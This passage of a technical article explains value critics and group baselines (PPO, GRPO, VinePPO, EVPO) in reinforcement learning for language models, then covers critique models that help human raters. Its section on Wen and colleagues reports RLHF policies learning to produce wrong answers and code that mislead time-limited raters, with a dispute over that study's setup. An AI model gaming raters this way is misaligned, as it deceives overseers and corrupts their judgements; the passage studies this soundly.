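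Yuan and colleagues' remedy is *value pretraining*. They freeze the policy, generate answers with it, and train the critic on the actual final rewards before the policy starts to learn. The critic's loss falls steeply at first and then slowly. They interpret the steep part as the critic learning the right range of values, which an ordinary warm-up also achieves, and the slow part as learning which tokens help. After equal policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suggest that the longest run overfitted.

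### How the reward fades in a long answer

The GAE formula can be rearranged to show how much of an advantage comes from the reward $R$ and how much from the critic:

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{T-t}R + (1-\lambda)\left[V(s_{t+1})+\lambda V(s_{t+2})+\dots\right] - V(s_t)$$

The weights on the reward and on the later predictions add up to 1. The reward's weight is 0.95², about 90%, for the first token of the three-token answer, but only 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%, for a token 100 places before the end. Nearly all of that earlier token's advantage comes from comparing the critic's predictions with one another. Ordinary chat answers are long enough for this to happen, and reasoning models write thousands of tokens.

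The critic's own target is the same mixture without the final subtraction. Early in a long answer, the critic therefore trains mostly on its own predictions, and the reward has little effect on its target. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic, so that it learns from the real reward at every token, and kept a lower value for the policy to reduce noise.

How low to set the policy's $\lambda$ has to be determined by experiment. In their tests, accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 1, which removes the bias entirely, lowered accuracy by 12.5 points even with a pretrained critic.

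*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) went further and made the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the length $l$ of the answer, with $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha l)$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\lambda$ is 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The table shows accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, when each repair is removed in turn.

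| Version | Yuan and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Without value pretraining | not reported | 11 |
| Without separate λ for critic and policy | 29.4 | 33 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 41.9 (the full method) | 45 |
| All repairs | 41.9 | 60 |

Yuan and colleagues ran these tests with 8,000 tokens of context; with 16,000, the full method reached 48.8. The losses in the right-hand column aren't each repair's share of the gain, because the repairs depend on one another. Yue and colleagues also made four changes unrelated to the critic's training or to $\lambda$, and removing any one of those lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. All seven losses add up to 123 points, although the whole improvement over standard PPO is 55. The other repairs seem to need value pretraining, since training collapsed without it whatever else was in place. AIME 2024 has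 only 30 problems, but gaps of this size are far larger than one or two lucky answers could produce.

Length-adaptive $\lambda$ does little to carry the reward back to the opening of an answer. At any length, the reward's weight at the first token is roughly $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or about two billionths when $\alpha = 0.05$. With that $\alpha$, the formula extends the span of later text that influences each advantage to about 5% of the answer, so the advantages before the last part of the answer still depend on the critic.

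### Value flattening

Training the critic with $\lambda = 1$ keeps its own errors out of its training targets, but gives every token in an answer the same target. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that critics trained this way give nearly the same prediction throughout an answer, even where the chance of success changes sharply. They call this *value flattening*.

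The true values were estimated from 64 answers by a Qwen3-4B policy in training, each stopped at 19 places 5% of its length apart. From each place the policy wrote between 128 and 256 new continuations, at least 155,000 in total, and the share that reached the right answer served as the value. These values often jumped between neighbouring places, but the critic's predictions barely moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. As training went on, the critic became better at telling successful answers from failed ones, while its predictions varied less within each answer.

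Part of the explanation is in the loss. Let $v_t$ be the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar{v}$ the average prediction over the answer. Each error splits into two parts, $v_t - R = (\bar{v}-R) + (v_t-\bar{v})$. Squaring gives a cross term, $2(\bar{v}-R)(v_t-\bar{v})$, which vanishes when averaged over the answer, because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t-R)^2 = (\bar{v}-R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t-\bar{v})^2$$

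The last term is the variance of the predictions within the answer, and all of it adds to the critic's loss. Suppose the reward is 1 and the critic predicts 0.2 and then 0.8. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. A flat prediction of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of 0.2 and 0.8. If the answer had failed, with a reward of 0, the difference would have been the same.

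Over many answers, a critic can still do better by varying its predictions than by keeping them flat. Suppose half of all answers reach a point where the chance of success is 0.8 and the other half reach one where it is 0.2. Predicting 0.5 at both points gives an average squared error of 0.25, while predicting 0.8 and 0.2 correctly gives 0.16. But the critic needs data from many similar points to learn which are promising, and in a long answer almost every partial text is new. Until it has learned this, the penalty pushes it towards flat predictions.

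A second cause, according to Li and colleagues, is that neighbouring positions differ by a single token, so the critic represents them almost identically and their updates push its parameters in nearly the same direction. Thousands of training positions in one answer therefore carry far less information than the same number of independent positions would. The problem also appeared in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, where the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew.

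A critic that predicts the same value at every token loses most of the benefit of having a critic. If it predicted 0.67 throughout the three-token answer, all three tokens would get an advantage of 0.33 with $\lambda = 1$. For the last token, that is more than three times the correct advantage of 0.1, because success was already 90% likely before the policy wrote it. Averaged over enough answers, this error would cancel, as it does for any critic with $\lambda = 1$. In a finite batch it doesn't cancel fully, and with several updates per batch it can also change which tokens PPO clips.

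### Training the critic on fewer tokens

Li and colleagues' fix, SP3O, applies the critic's loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of each answer's length, plus 95% for answers of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and nothing else in PPO changes.

| Average accuracy | Standard PPO | SP3O |
|---|---|---|
| 4B policy, seven mathematics tests | 37.60 | 45.57 |
| 4B policy, six other reasoning tests | 51.95 | 59.28 |
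| 8B policy, seven mathematics tests | 48.50 | 50.51 |
| 8B policy, six other reasoning tests | 64.38 | 66.37 |

The critic's squared error against the sampled values also fell, by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three supervised places. The larger policy gained only a quarter as much as the smaller one.

The results are stronger evidence that the fix works than that the explanation for it is correct. Three places chosen at random gave 36.59 on the 4B mathematics average, slightly worse than standard PPO, even though random places reduce the variance penalty just as much as fixed ones. Random places are also usually spread out, with all three more than 5% of the answer's length apart about 73% of the time. So something else about fixed places, perhaps that they reliably cover the end of the answer, must also matter. Dropping the extra place at 95% lowered accuracy to 44.10 and raised the rate of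 repetitive answers from 1.12% to 18.33%. With 16 or 64 places, performance was close to that of standard PPO.

### Sampling the value instead of predicting it

The continuations that Li and colleagues used as a reference can also replace the critic during training. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) did this in *VinePPO* after finding that PPO's value critic was barely better than chance at picking the best of several next steps in a mathematics solution. A language model can restart from an earlier point because it needs only the partial text, whereas a robot can't easily return to an earlier moment and try again.

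VinePPO splits an answer into reasoning steps. At each boundary, the policy generates several continuations, and their average reward is the value estimate. If 5 of 8 continuations succeed before a step and 7 of 8 succeed after it, the step's advantage is 0.875 − 0.625, or 0.25, and every token in the step is assigned that advantage. With only eight samples the estimate is noisy, and its standard error is about 0.17 when the true value is 0.6. But the noise isn't biased toward any kind of step, so it averages out, unlike a critic's systematic errors.

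Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this with language models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. They tuned PPO extensively and then changed only how it computed the advantages. VinePPO beat PPO and the other methods tested. Each training round took longer because the model had to generate extra text, but VinePPO needed fewer rounds and reached the others' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. It also scored higher on new problems than the other methods did at the same training accuracy. This is fairly direct evidence that errors in PPO's critic had been limiting the policy's performance.

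Longer answers require more computation, since they have more boundaries and each continuation takes longer to generate. Sampling also doesn't remove the errors of a learned reward model, only those of the critic.

### Critics that see the reference answer

Developers discard the value critic after training, so they can give it information that the policy won't have in use. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) gave the critic the reference answer to each mathematics problem. The answer makes the true value of a partial solution easier to predict without changing it. A critic without the answer has to solve the problem before it can predict whether a partial solution is leading to the right answer.

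They first rebuilt the rest of the recipe, using 1,460 problems that a small policy could already solve. Any sound method should reach nearly full reward on these, but standard PPO collapsed. PPO's clip limits the relative change in a token's probability, so a rare token can go only from 0.001 to 0.0012, while a common one can go from 0.5 to 0.6. Limiting the absolute change instead made training stable with $\lambda = 1$, but training failed again with $\lambda = 0.99$, where the critic's errors reach the policy. The critic was predicting values outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and forcing its output into that range with an arctangent function restored stability.

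The usual check on a critic, which measures how well it fits its training target, had missed such problems. When the target includes the critic's own predictions, the critic can fit it almost perfectly and still predict the reward badly. Training the critic on the final reward alone, as Yuan and colleagues had done, made the check meaningful and training more stable.

Qi and colleagues also dropped a common step that rescales the advantages in each batch to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a batch with only the three-token answer, the advantages 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 average 0.33. Subtracting this average makes the third advantage negative, so PPO would lower the probability of the last token of a correct answer. Rescaling also magnifies noise late in training. When the policy has little left to learn and the advantages have shrunk to 0.01, dividing by their small standard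 deviation makes them large again.

On a set of about 40,300 problems, bounding the values and leaving the advantages unscaled were enough to beat a strong PPO baseline that already used separate and length-adaptive $\lambda$. With a 30-billion-parameter policy, the baseline stopped improving on AIME 2025 after the first 100 steps, while the new recipe reached much higher accuracy. Qi and colleagues report most of these results as training curves, so the gains are harder to quantify than those from the other repairs.

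Giving the critic the reference answer had mixed effects. On the large set it sped up training, made the critic more accurate and improved the policy's results on AIME 2025. Official solutions helped modestly, although only about 7,300 problems had one. On the small set the policy learned faster but began to overfit sooner. In a third test, a language model graded open-ended answers against a rubric, which the critic was also given. The critic's predictions improved but the policy did not, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

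That third test is the closest to RLHF. When human preferences define the reward, there is usually no reference answer to give the critic. Bounding the values also requires a known reward range, which a rule or rubric has by construction but a reward model's raw score does not.

### Value critics that reason in text

A standard critic must estimate value in one pass through the network, however hard the problem. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that critics are limited by this design as well as by their training. Results in complexity theory suggest that some value functions need more sequential steps than a network of fixed depth can perform, and that writing out intermediate reasoning supplies those steps. The argument concerns worst cases and rests on a widely believed but unproven conjecture, so they also ran an experiment. They trained standard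 critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict the success of one fixed policy. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and results varied a lot from run to run.

Their alternative, GenAC, uses a language model that first reasons in text about a partial solution and then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which they divide by 10. It resembles a critique model, but it predicts whether this particular policy will succeed from here instead of judging whether the work so far is sound. The prompt therefore includes the policy's size and recent success rate. A trained critic with 8 billion parameters had a mean squared error of 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5, which had the same prompt but no training for the task.

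The critic learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of $1-(r-v)^2$ for predicting $v$ when the outcome is $r$ (1 for success, 0 for failure). Its average reward is highest when $v$ equals the policy's true success rate. If the policy succeeds 70% of the time, a prediction of 0.7 receives 0.91 after a success and 0.51 after a failure, or 0.79 on average, while a prediction of 1 averages only 0.70.

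GenAC's errors were smaller than a standard critic's at every size and shrank as the models grew. On new problems like those in training, its squared error was 20% lower, and on AIME 2024 it was 52% lower. This matters because the policy keeps changing during training and writes text that the critic has not met before. GenAC was also better at picking the best of several next steps, although far from reliable:

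| Possible next steps | Chance | Standard critic | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The policy gained much less than the critic did. An 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 51.90% on six mathematics tests with GenAC, compared with 50.39% with Yuan and colleagues' version of PPO. Most of the difference comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where the policy gained about 4 points each. On the other four tests, the methods were within a point of each other. The improvement is probably real, because GenAC's lead was still growing late in training and GenAC also led in repeated runs. GenAC uses about 2.1 times as much computation per round as standard PPO.

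## Training without a value critic, and when having one pays

GenAC makes the value critic more accurate by giving it more computation. Many developers instead train without a critic. They still need to estimate the expected reward, which they do by having the policy answer the same prompt several times.

### Answers as each other's baseline

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The *leave-one-out* method (RLOO) compares each answer with the average of the others. With $G$ answers, the advantage of answer $i$ is

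$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

The correct answer gets an advantage of 1, and each wrong one gets 0 − 1/3, or about −0.33. The average reward of the other answers doesn't depend on the words of the answer being scored, so errors in that average add noise to the update but no bias, as with a value critic at $\lambda = 1$.

Subtracting the average of the whole group is simpler. Here that average is 0.25, so the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25, three quarters of the leave-one-out values. For a group of size $G$, the factor is $1 - 1/G$. The average update is slightly smaller but, as Wei and colleagues show, keeps the same direction.

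### GRPO and Dr. GRPO

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning in 2024, also divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards. A later variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), leaves the division out. With $\bar{r}$ as the group's average reward:

$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma} \qquad \hat{A}_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = r_i-\bar{r}$$

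When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the answers is correct, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In the example, $\sigma$ is 0.433, so GRPO's advantages are about 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that such a group contributes only the KL term to the update, since GRPO usually puts that term in the loss instead of the reward. These groups occur often on hard problems. If a policy succeeds 10% of the time, all the rewards are equal in 66% of groups of four and 19% of groups of 16. DAPO, another variant, discards these groups and samples new ones.

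For the same policy and groups of four, an average of 29% of the answers in the remaining groups are correct, so the baseline is nearly three times too high. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of error without removing it.

The division also changes how much each prompt counts. *What Broke & Why* warns that it favours prompts whose answers are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. In a group of eight with seven correct answers, the one wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for a wrong answer in an evenly split group. But the seven correct answers get only 0.38 each, so the average size of the advantages is 0.66, compared with 1 in the split group. Without the division, the averages would be 0.22 and 0.5. Dividing therefore increases the relative weight of nearly unanimous prompts, but evenly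 split prompts still count more.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the same effect as a change of goal. With large groups, GRPO behaves like leave-one-out training that maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a small improvement on a problem the policy solves 1% of the time counts about five times as much as the same improvement at 50%.

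This may be useful when a rule checks the answers, since a rare correct solution is worth learning from. It's riskier with a learned reward model. Suppose the reward model that gave the buggy `n_lists` function 1.1 and the correct version 0.8 scores a group of one buggy answer and three correct ones. GRPO's advantages are again 1.73 for the bug and −0.58 for the correct versions, as if the bug had been the only right answer. They would be the same if the margin were 0.003 instead of 0.3. Dr. GRPO's advantages would be 0.225 and −0.075. Dividing by the standard deviation would, however, stop bunched scores from shrinking the advantages, which was the problem in Razin and colleagues' experiments with RLOO.

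The original GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one, so the policy can reduce the penalty per token by making wrong answers longer. Dr. GRPO removes this division too. This makes the loss roughly 1,000 to 30,000 times larger, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), so developers may need to retune any settings that depend on its scale.

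### What the critic takes with it

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the value critic is typically as large as the policy. Removing the critic reduces the four models of classic PPO to three, or to two when a rule supplies the reward, and saves the computation needed to train it. However, Lambert observes that GRPO usually needs far more answers per prompt.

Replacing the value critic with a group's average reward loses the ability to assign credit to individual tokens, because the average works like a critic that predicts the same value at every token. It estimates the reward the policy can expect at the start of an answer and becomes less accurate as the answer goes on.

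Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, tried to recover some of this without a critic. Their method spreads credit back to earlier tokens with GAE's weights, but replaces each token's temporal-difference error with the answer's group advantage. Across four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 1.2 to 5.8 points higher than with GRPO.

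Better credit assignment may not explain GRPO-λ's gain. All tokens in an answer share one group advantage, so the extra weight depends only on a token's position. The formula gives early tokens more weight than the last ones, but a variant that favours later tokens did about as well. Parthasarathi and colleagues also limited negative advantages to −0.1 in the GRPO-λ runs, which may explain part of the gain. The policy moved further from its starting point in these runs than it did with GRPO.

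### PPO and GRPO under the same objective

Published comparisons of PPO and GRPO usually use one batch size and change several other things at once. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size and gave both methods the same objective:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\mathcal{M}(\rho_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the same probability ratio as in PPO's clipped objective. $\mathcal{M}$ keeps the ratio if it is between 0.5 and 5 and drops the token otherwise. Only the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ differed between the methods. GRPO generally used 16 answers per prompt and PPO used one, but the total number of answers in a batch was the same.

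Of their more than 1,200 training runs, 96 used language models. The rest trained small networks to balance a simulated pendulum or move a simulated jointed runner called HalfCheetah forward. These episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, with the reward only at the end. For mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems. For terminal tasks, they trained Qwen3.5-4B to complete jobs by typing commands over up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests determined the reward.

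PPO used a length-adaptive $\lambda$, set to rely on the critic heavily, moderately or lightly. At the first token of a long answer, the actual reward had almost no weight in the heavy setting, 14% in the moderate setting and 51% in the light setting. The table shows the batch size from which GRPO led, or from which PPO no longer led if the two ended tied. A lead is a gap of more than twice its standard error.

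| Task | Against heavy reliance | Against moderate | Against light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
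| HalfCheetah, 200 | Tie from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Mathematics | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

Longer episodes generally pushed the crossover to larger batches, and so did the harder control task. The exception is HalfCheetah with 200 actions, where PPO with heavy reliance lost its lead at only 256. In the language-model tasks GRPO overtook PPO only when PPO relied heavily on its critic. The average test scores show how large the differences were:

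| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal tasks, 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal tasks, 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal tasks, 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

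Even with only four answers per batch, GRPO raised the mathematics model's score by 20 points from its starting score of 20.0, and the best critic added 2.7 more. The critic helped more on terminal tasks, adding up to 5.9 points. Making the critic more accurate had little effect on the trained policy's performance. In mathematics, a critic given the reference solution explained 97% of the variation in rewards at the last token, compared with 53% for one without it, but the resulting policies scored within a point of each other.

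### Alignment and noise

Wei and colleagues explain the crossover by the direction of the update, because optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore its size. They describe each method with two numbers. *Alignment*, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true one, so 1 is perfect. The *noise scale*, $\nu$, is the variance of the gradient relative to the squared length of its average. For a batch of $B$ answers, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

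$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that PPO has an alignment of 0.9 and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. With 100 answers, PPO's expected cosine is 0.64 and GRPO's is 0.30. The two are equal at about 3,700 answers, and with 10,000, PPO reaches 0.90 and GRPO 0.95. More answers reduce the noise but can't raise the expected cosine above a method's alignment, which a critic's systematic errors lower. Relying less on the critic brings PPO's alignment closer to GRPO's, which moves the crossover to a larger batch or removes it.

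A longer task adds noise because a single reward applies to more actions. With rewards between 0 and 1 and some further assumptions, the variance grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. As the number of actions increased from 5 to 200, GRPO's measured noise scale rose from 13 to 533 for the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for HalfCheetah.

The formula predicted the measured cosines well, with a median error of 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had the lower alignment, and it had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. These measurements come only from the control tasks. The account is less certain for language models, because their training reuses slightly outdated answers and rescales gradients in other ways. Their scores do follow the same pattern.

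### What a critic costs in computation

At the same batch size, PPO uses more compute than GRPO because the critic must also be trained and run. But if the critic allows a smaller batch, the policy generates fewer answers. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per batch matched GRPO with 512 and used an estimated 91 H100 hours instead of 342. This estimate excludes about 50 hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Including all of it raises the total for this run to about 141 hours, still less than half of GRPO's.

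The advantage of having a critic disappears at 2,048 answers per batch, where GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18–29% less computation. In mathematics, GRPO scored best at 1,024 answers per batch, and no larger batch with either method scored higher, despite using more computation. These estimates exclude the CPUs that run the terminal sandboxes. CPU use rises with the number of attempts, so including it would make small batches with a critic look better.

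These results may not carry over to other systems. Wei and colleagues used only one starting model for each language task, of 3 or 4 billion parameters, and didn't vary the size of the critic. Each terminal result comes from a single training seed, and its error bar covers repeated tests of the finished model but not differences between training runs. Within each task, the researchers kept the number of updates and the policy's learning rate the same for every batch size, so runs with larger batches trained on more answers and may have needed different settings. No run used a learned reward model.

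### Using the critic only while it helps

A critic usually improves during training, so a developer doesn't have to choose once for the whole run. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, switch between the critic and the group average according to *explained variance*. With $R$ as the reward and $\hat{V}$ as the critic's prediction:

$$\text{EV} = 1-\frac{\text{Var}(R-\hat{V})}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

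Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and partway through each answer the critic predicts 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. Its errors have a variance of 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the rewards, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84. If it instead predicts 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, the explained variance is −1.56. If it predicts the same value for all four answers, the explained variance is 0.

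EVPO uses the critic as its baseline when the explained variance is above zero, and the group average otherwise. Pan and colleagues show that at zero the critic's errors vary as much as the true values do, and prove that switching there never gives the advantages more variance than the better of the two baselines would. The proof assumes that the explained variance is known exactly, but in training it is estimated from a small batch. Explained variance also doesn't reflect constant errors, so a critic whose predictions are all 0.5 too high gets the same score as one without that error.

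They tested the method on the grid games Sokoban (pushing a box to a target) and FrozenLake, the online shopping task WebShop, and competition mathematics. The policy had 7 billion parameters for mathematics and 3 billion for the other tasks.

| Best success rate in training | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
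| Mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

Each figure is a run's best validation result on 32 problems with 16 attempts each. That is a small set for judging a gain of about 4 points in mathematics, but the gain in Sokoban is too large to dismiss for that reason. PPO's lead over GRPO on the games fits Wei and colleagues' findings, since the Sokoban runs used batches of only 128 attempts.

Pan and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. In Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero for about the first 150 steps of PPO. Replacing the critic with the average reward during the first 50 steps made training faster and more stable, as did pretraining the critic. In FrozenLake, adding random noise to a trained critic lowered performance, and each increase in noise lowered it further. Of five switching thresholds between −0.2 and 0.2, zero worked best.

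EVPO keeps the critic in memory even when it isn't using it, so it saves no memory compared with PPO. Pan and colleagues caution that explained variance may behave differently with a learned reward model, which they did not test.

### Why training without a critic works at all

Comparing answers in a group corrects some of the errors that come from giving every token in a long answer the same credit. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group. If the four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 all start with the same line, the correct answer adds 1.73 to that line's credit and each wrong one subtracts 0.58. Leaving length normalisation aside, these contributions cancel, so the net credit goes to the text after the answers diverge. Beyond that point no two answers share the same partial text, so telling good steps from bad ones takes many groups.

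Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, propose a further reason. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text when writing each token. When training adjusts the probability of a late token, the gradient also passes back through attention and changes how the model processes earlier tokens. They argue that this backward signal approximates the value gradient, which is how expected reward would change with the model's internal state. The signal can't pass through the random choice of a token, so the approximation should be better when the model is confident about its next token.

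They used the theory to predict how much 20 pretraining checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model would gain from GRPO. The predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gains. But the task was to copy one of four letters, and the reward was the probability of the correct letter, so there was no long answer to divide credit across. Ordinary GRPO also multiplies the backward signal by a single advantage for the whole answer, so a mistaken step in a correct answer still gets positive credit.

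The strongest argument for GRPO may be that value critics' estimates are often too flat or too biased to justify the memory and computation they require. When answers are short and take little compute to generate, developers can average out GRPO's noise with a larger batch.

The case for a critic is strongest when each attempt uses a lot of resources. In the terminal experiments, generating text took about 80% of GRPO's estimated processor time, not counting sandboxes, outside tools or a language model that grades the result. GRPO also needs several attempts at the same prompt, which isn't always possible. For example, if the reward comes from a real user's reaction, the developer usually sees a reaction to only one reply. PPO can learn from that reply because its critic estimates the expected reward.

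## Critique models that help human raters find mistakes

A value critic or a group average supplies the baseline for a score but doesn't change the score itself, which comes from people's comparisons of answers. Those people work under time limits, and they judge long or technical answers partly by how they look. A policy trained on their choices can then gain reward for answers that look right, even if they are wrong.

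### Answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this. They trained policies with PPO on two tasks with known correct answers, and had people judge answers from before and after training. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered two-choice questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the story. In the programming task, students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

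The reading task used two learned reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. The programming task had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' judgements, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another, while true correctness had a correlation of only 0.49.

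| Change after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The policies' actual correctness barely improved. The last row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so both figures are for the same questions. In the programming task, raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but the trained policy's could pass all three to five. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled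 control flow, which made them hard to check by reading. When Wen and colleagues trained the policies on true correctness instead, they improved and misled raters far less.

The reading results have a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories to a few hundred tokens, which left too little text to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it.

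Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They repeated only this one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters.

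Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many developers without a leading laboratory's computing budget also cut long texts, and that a hurried rater can't check a long article either. These are fair reasons to study this situation, but the 2024 paper had presented its setup as ordinary RLHF and had not mentioned the cuts. The reading task shows what can happen when a judge can't check an answer, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect when the judge can.

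The programming result seems more robust. Training cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions there too, and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. Those raters could run the code and earned more for correct judgements, but they didn't have a good idea of where to look for mistakes.

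### What a critique adds to a rater's own reading

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether a language model could help human raters find mistakes. They fine-tuned models on human demonstrations of several related tasks: summarising what a passage says on a topic, saying whether a summary has flaws, writing a critique of it, and judging whether a critique is helpful.

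Labellers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt or edit any of them. The summaries came from the model, a person writing in good faith, or a person who had planted a hard-to-spot flaw.

Labellers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They reported a flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, against 54% for labellers working alone, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, against 5.6. Accepting false criticisms could also increase the number of reported flaws, but the planted flaws provide a check because the person who planted each one knew what it was. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

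The same people also judged whether the other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of those written with assistance and 73% of those written without. Because assisted labellers wrote more criticisms, the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. These figures imply that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The critiques therefore increased valid and invalid criticisms in roughly equal proportion, and most of the extra flaws were minor.

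It isn't obvious how this carries over to RLHF, where raters compare answers instead of listing flaws. Saunders and colleagues first tried a comparison task and found it harder to work with. Their summaries were also fairly easy to judge, so assistance could add little. They expect assistance to matter more on tasks that people find hard, though a good result on an easy task doesn't guarantee a good result on a hard one.

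### Flaws a model can detect but doesn't state

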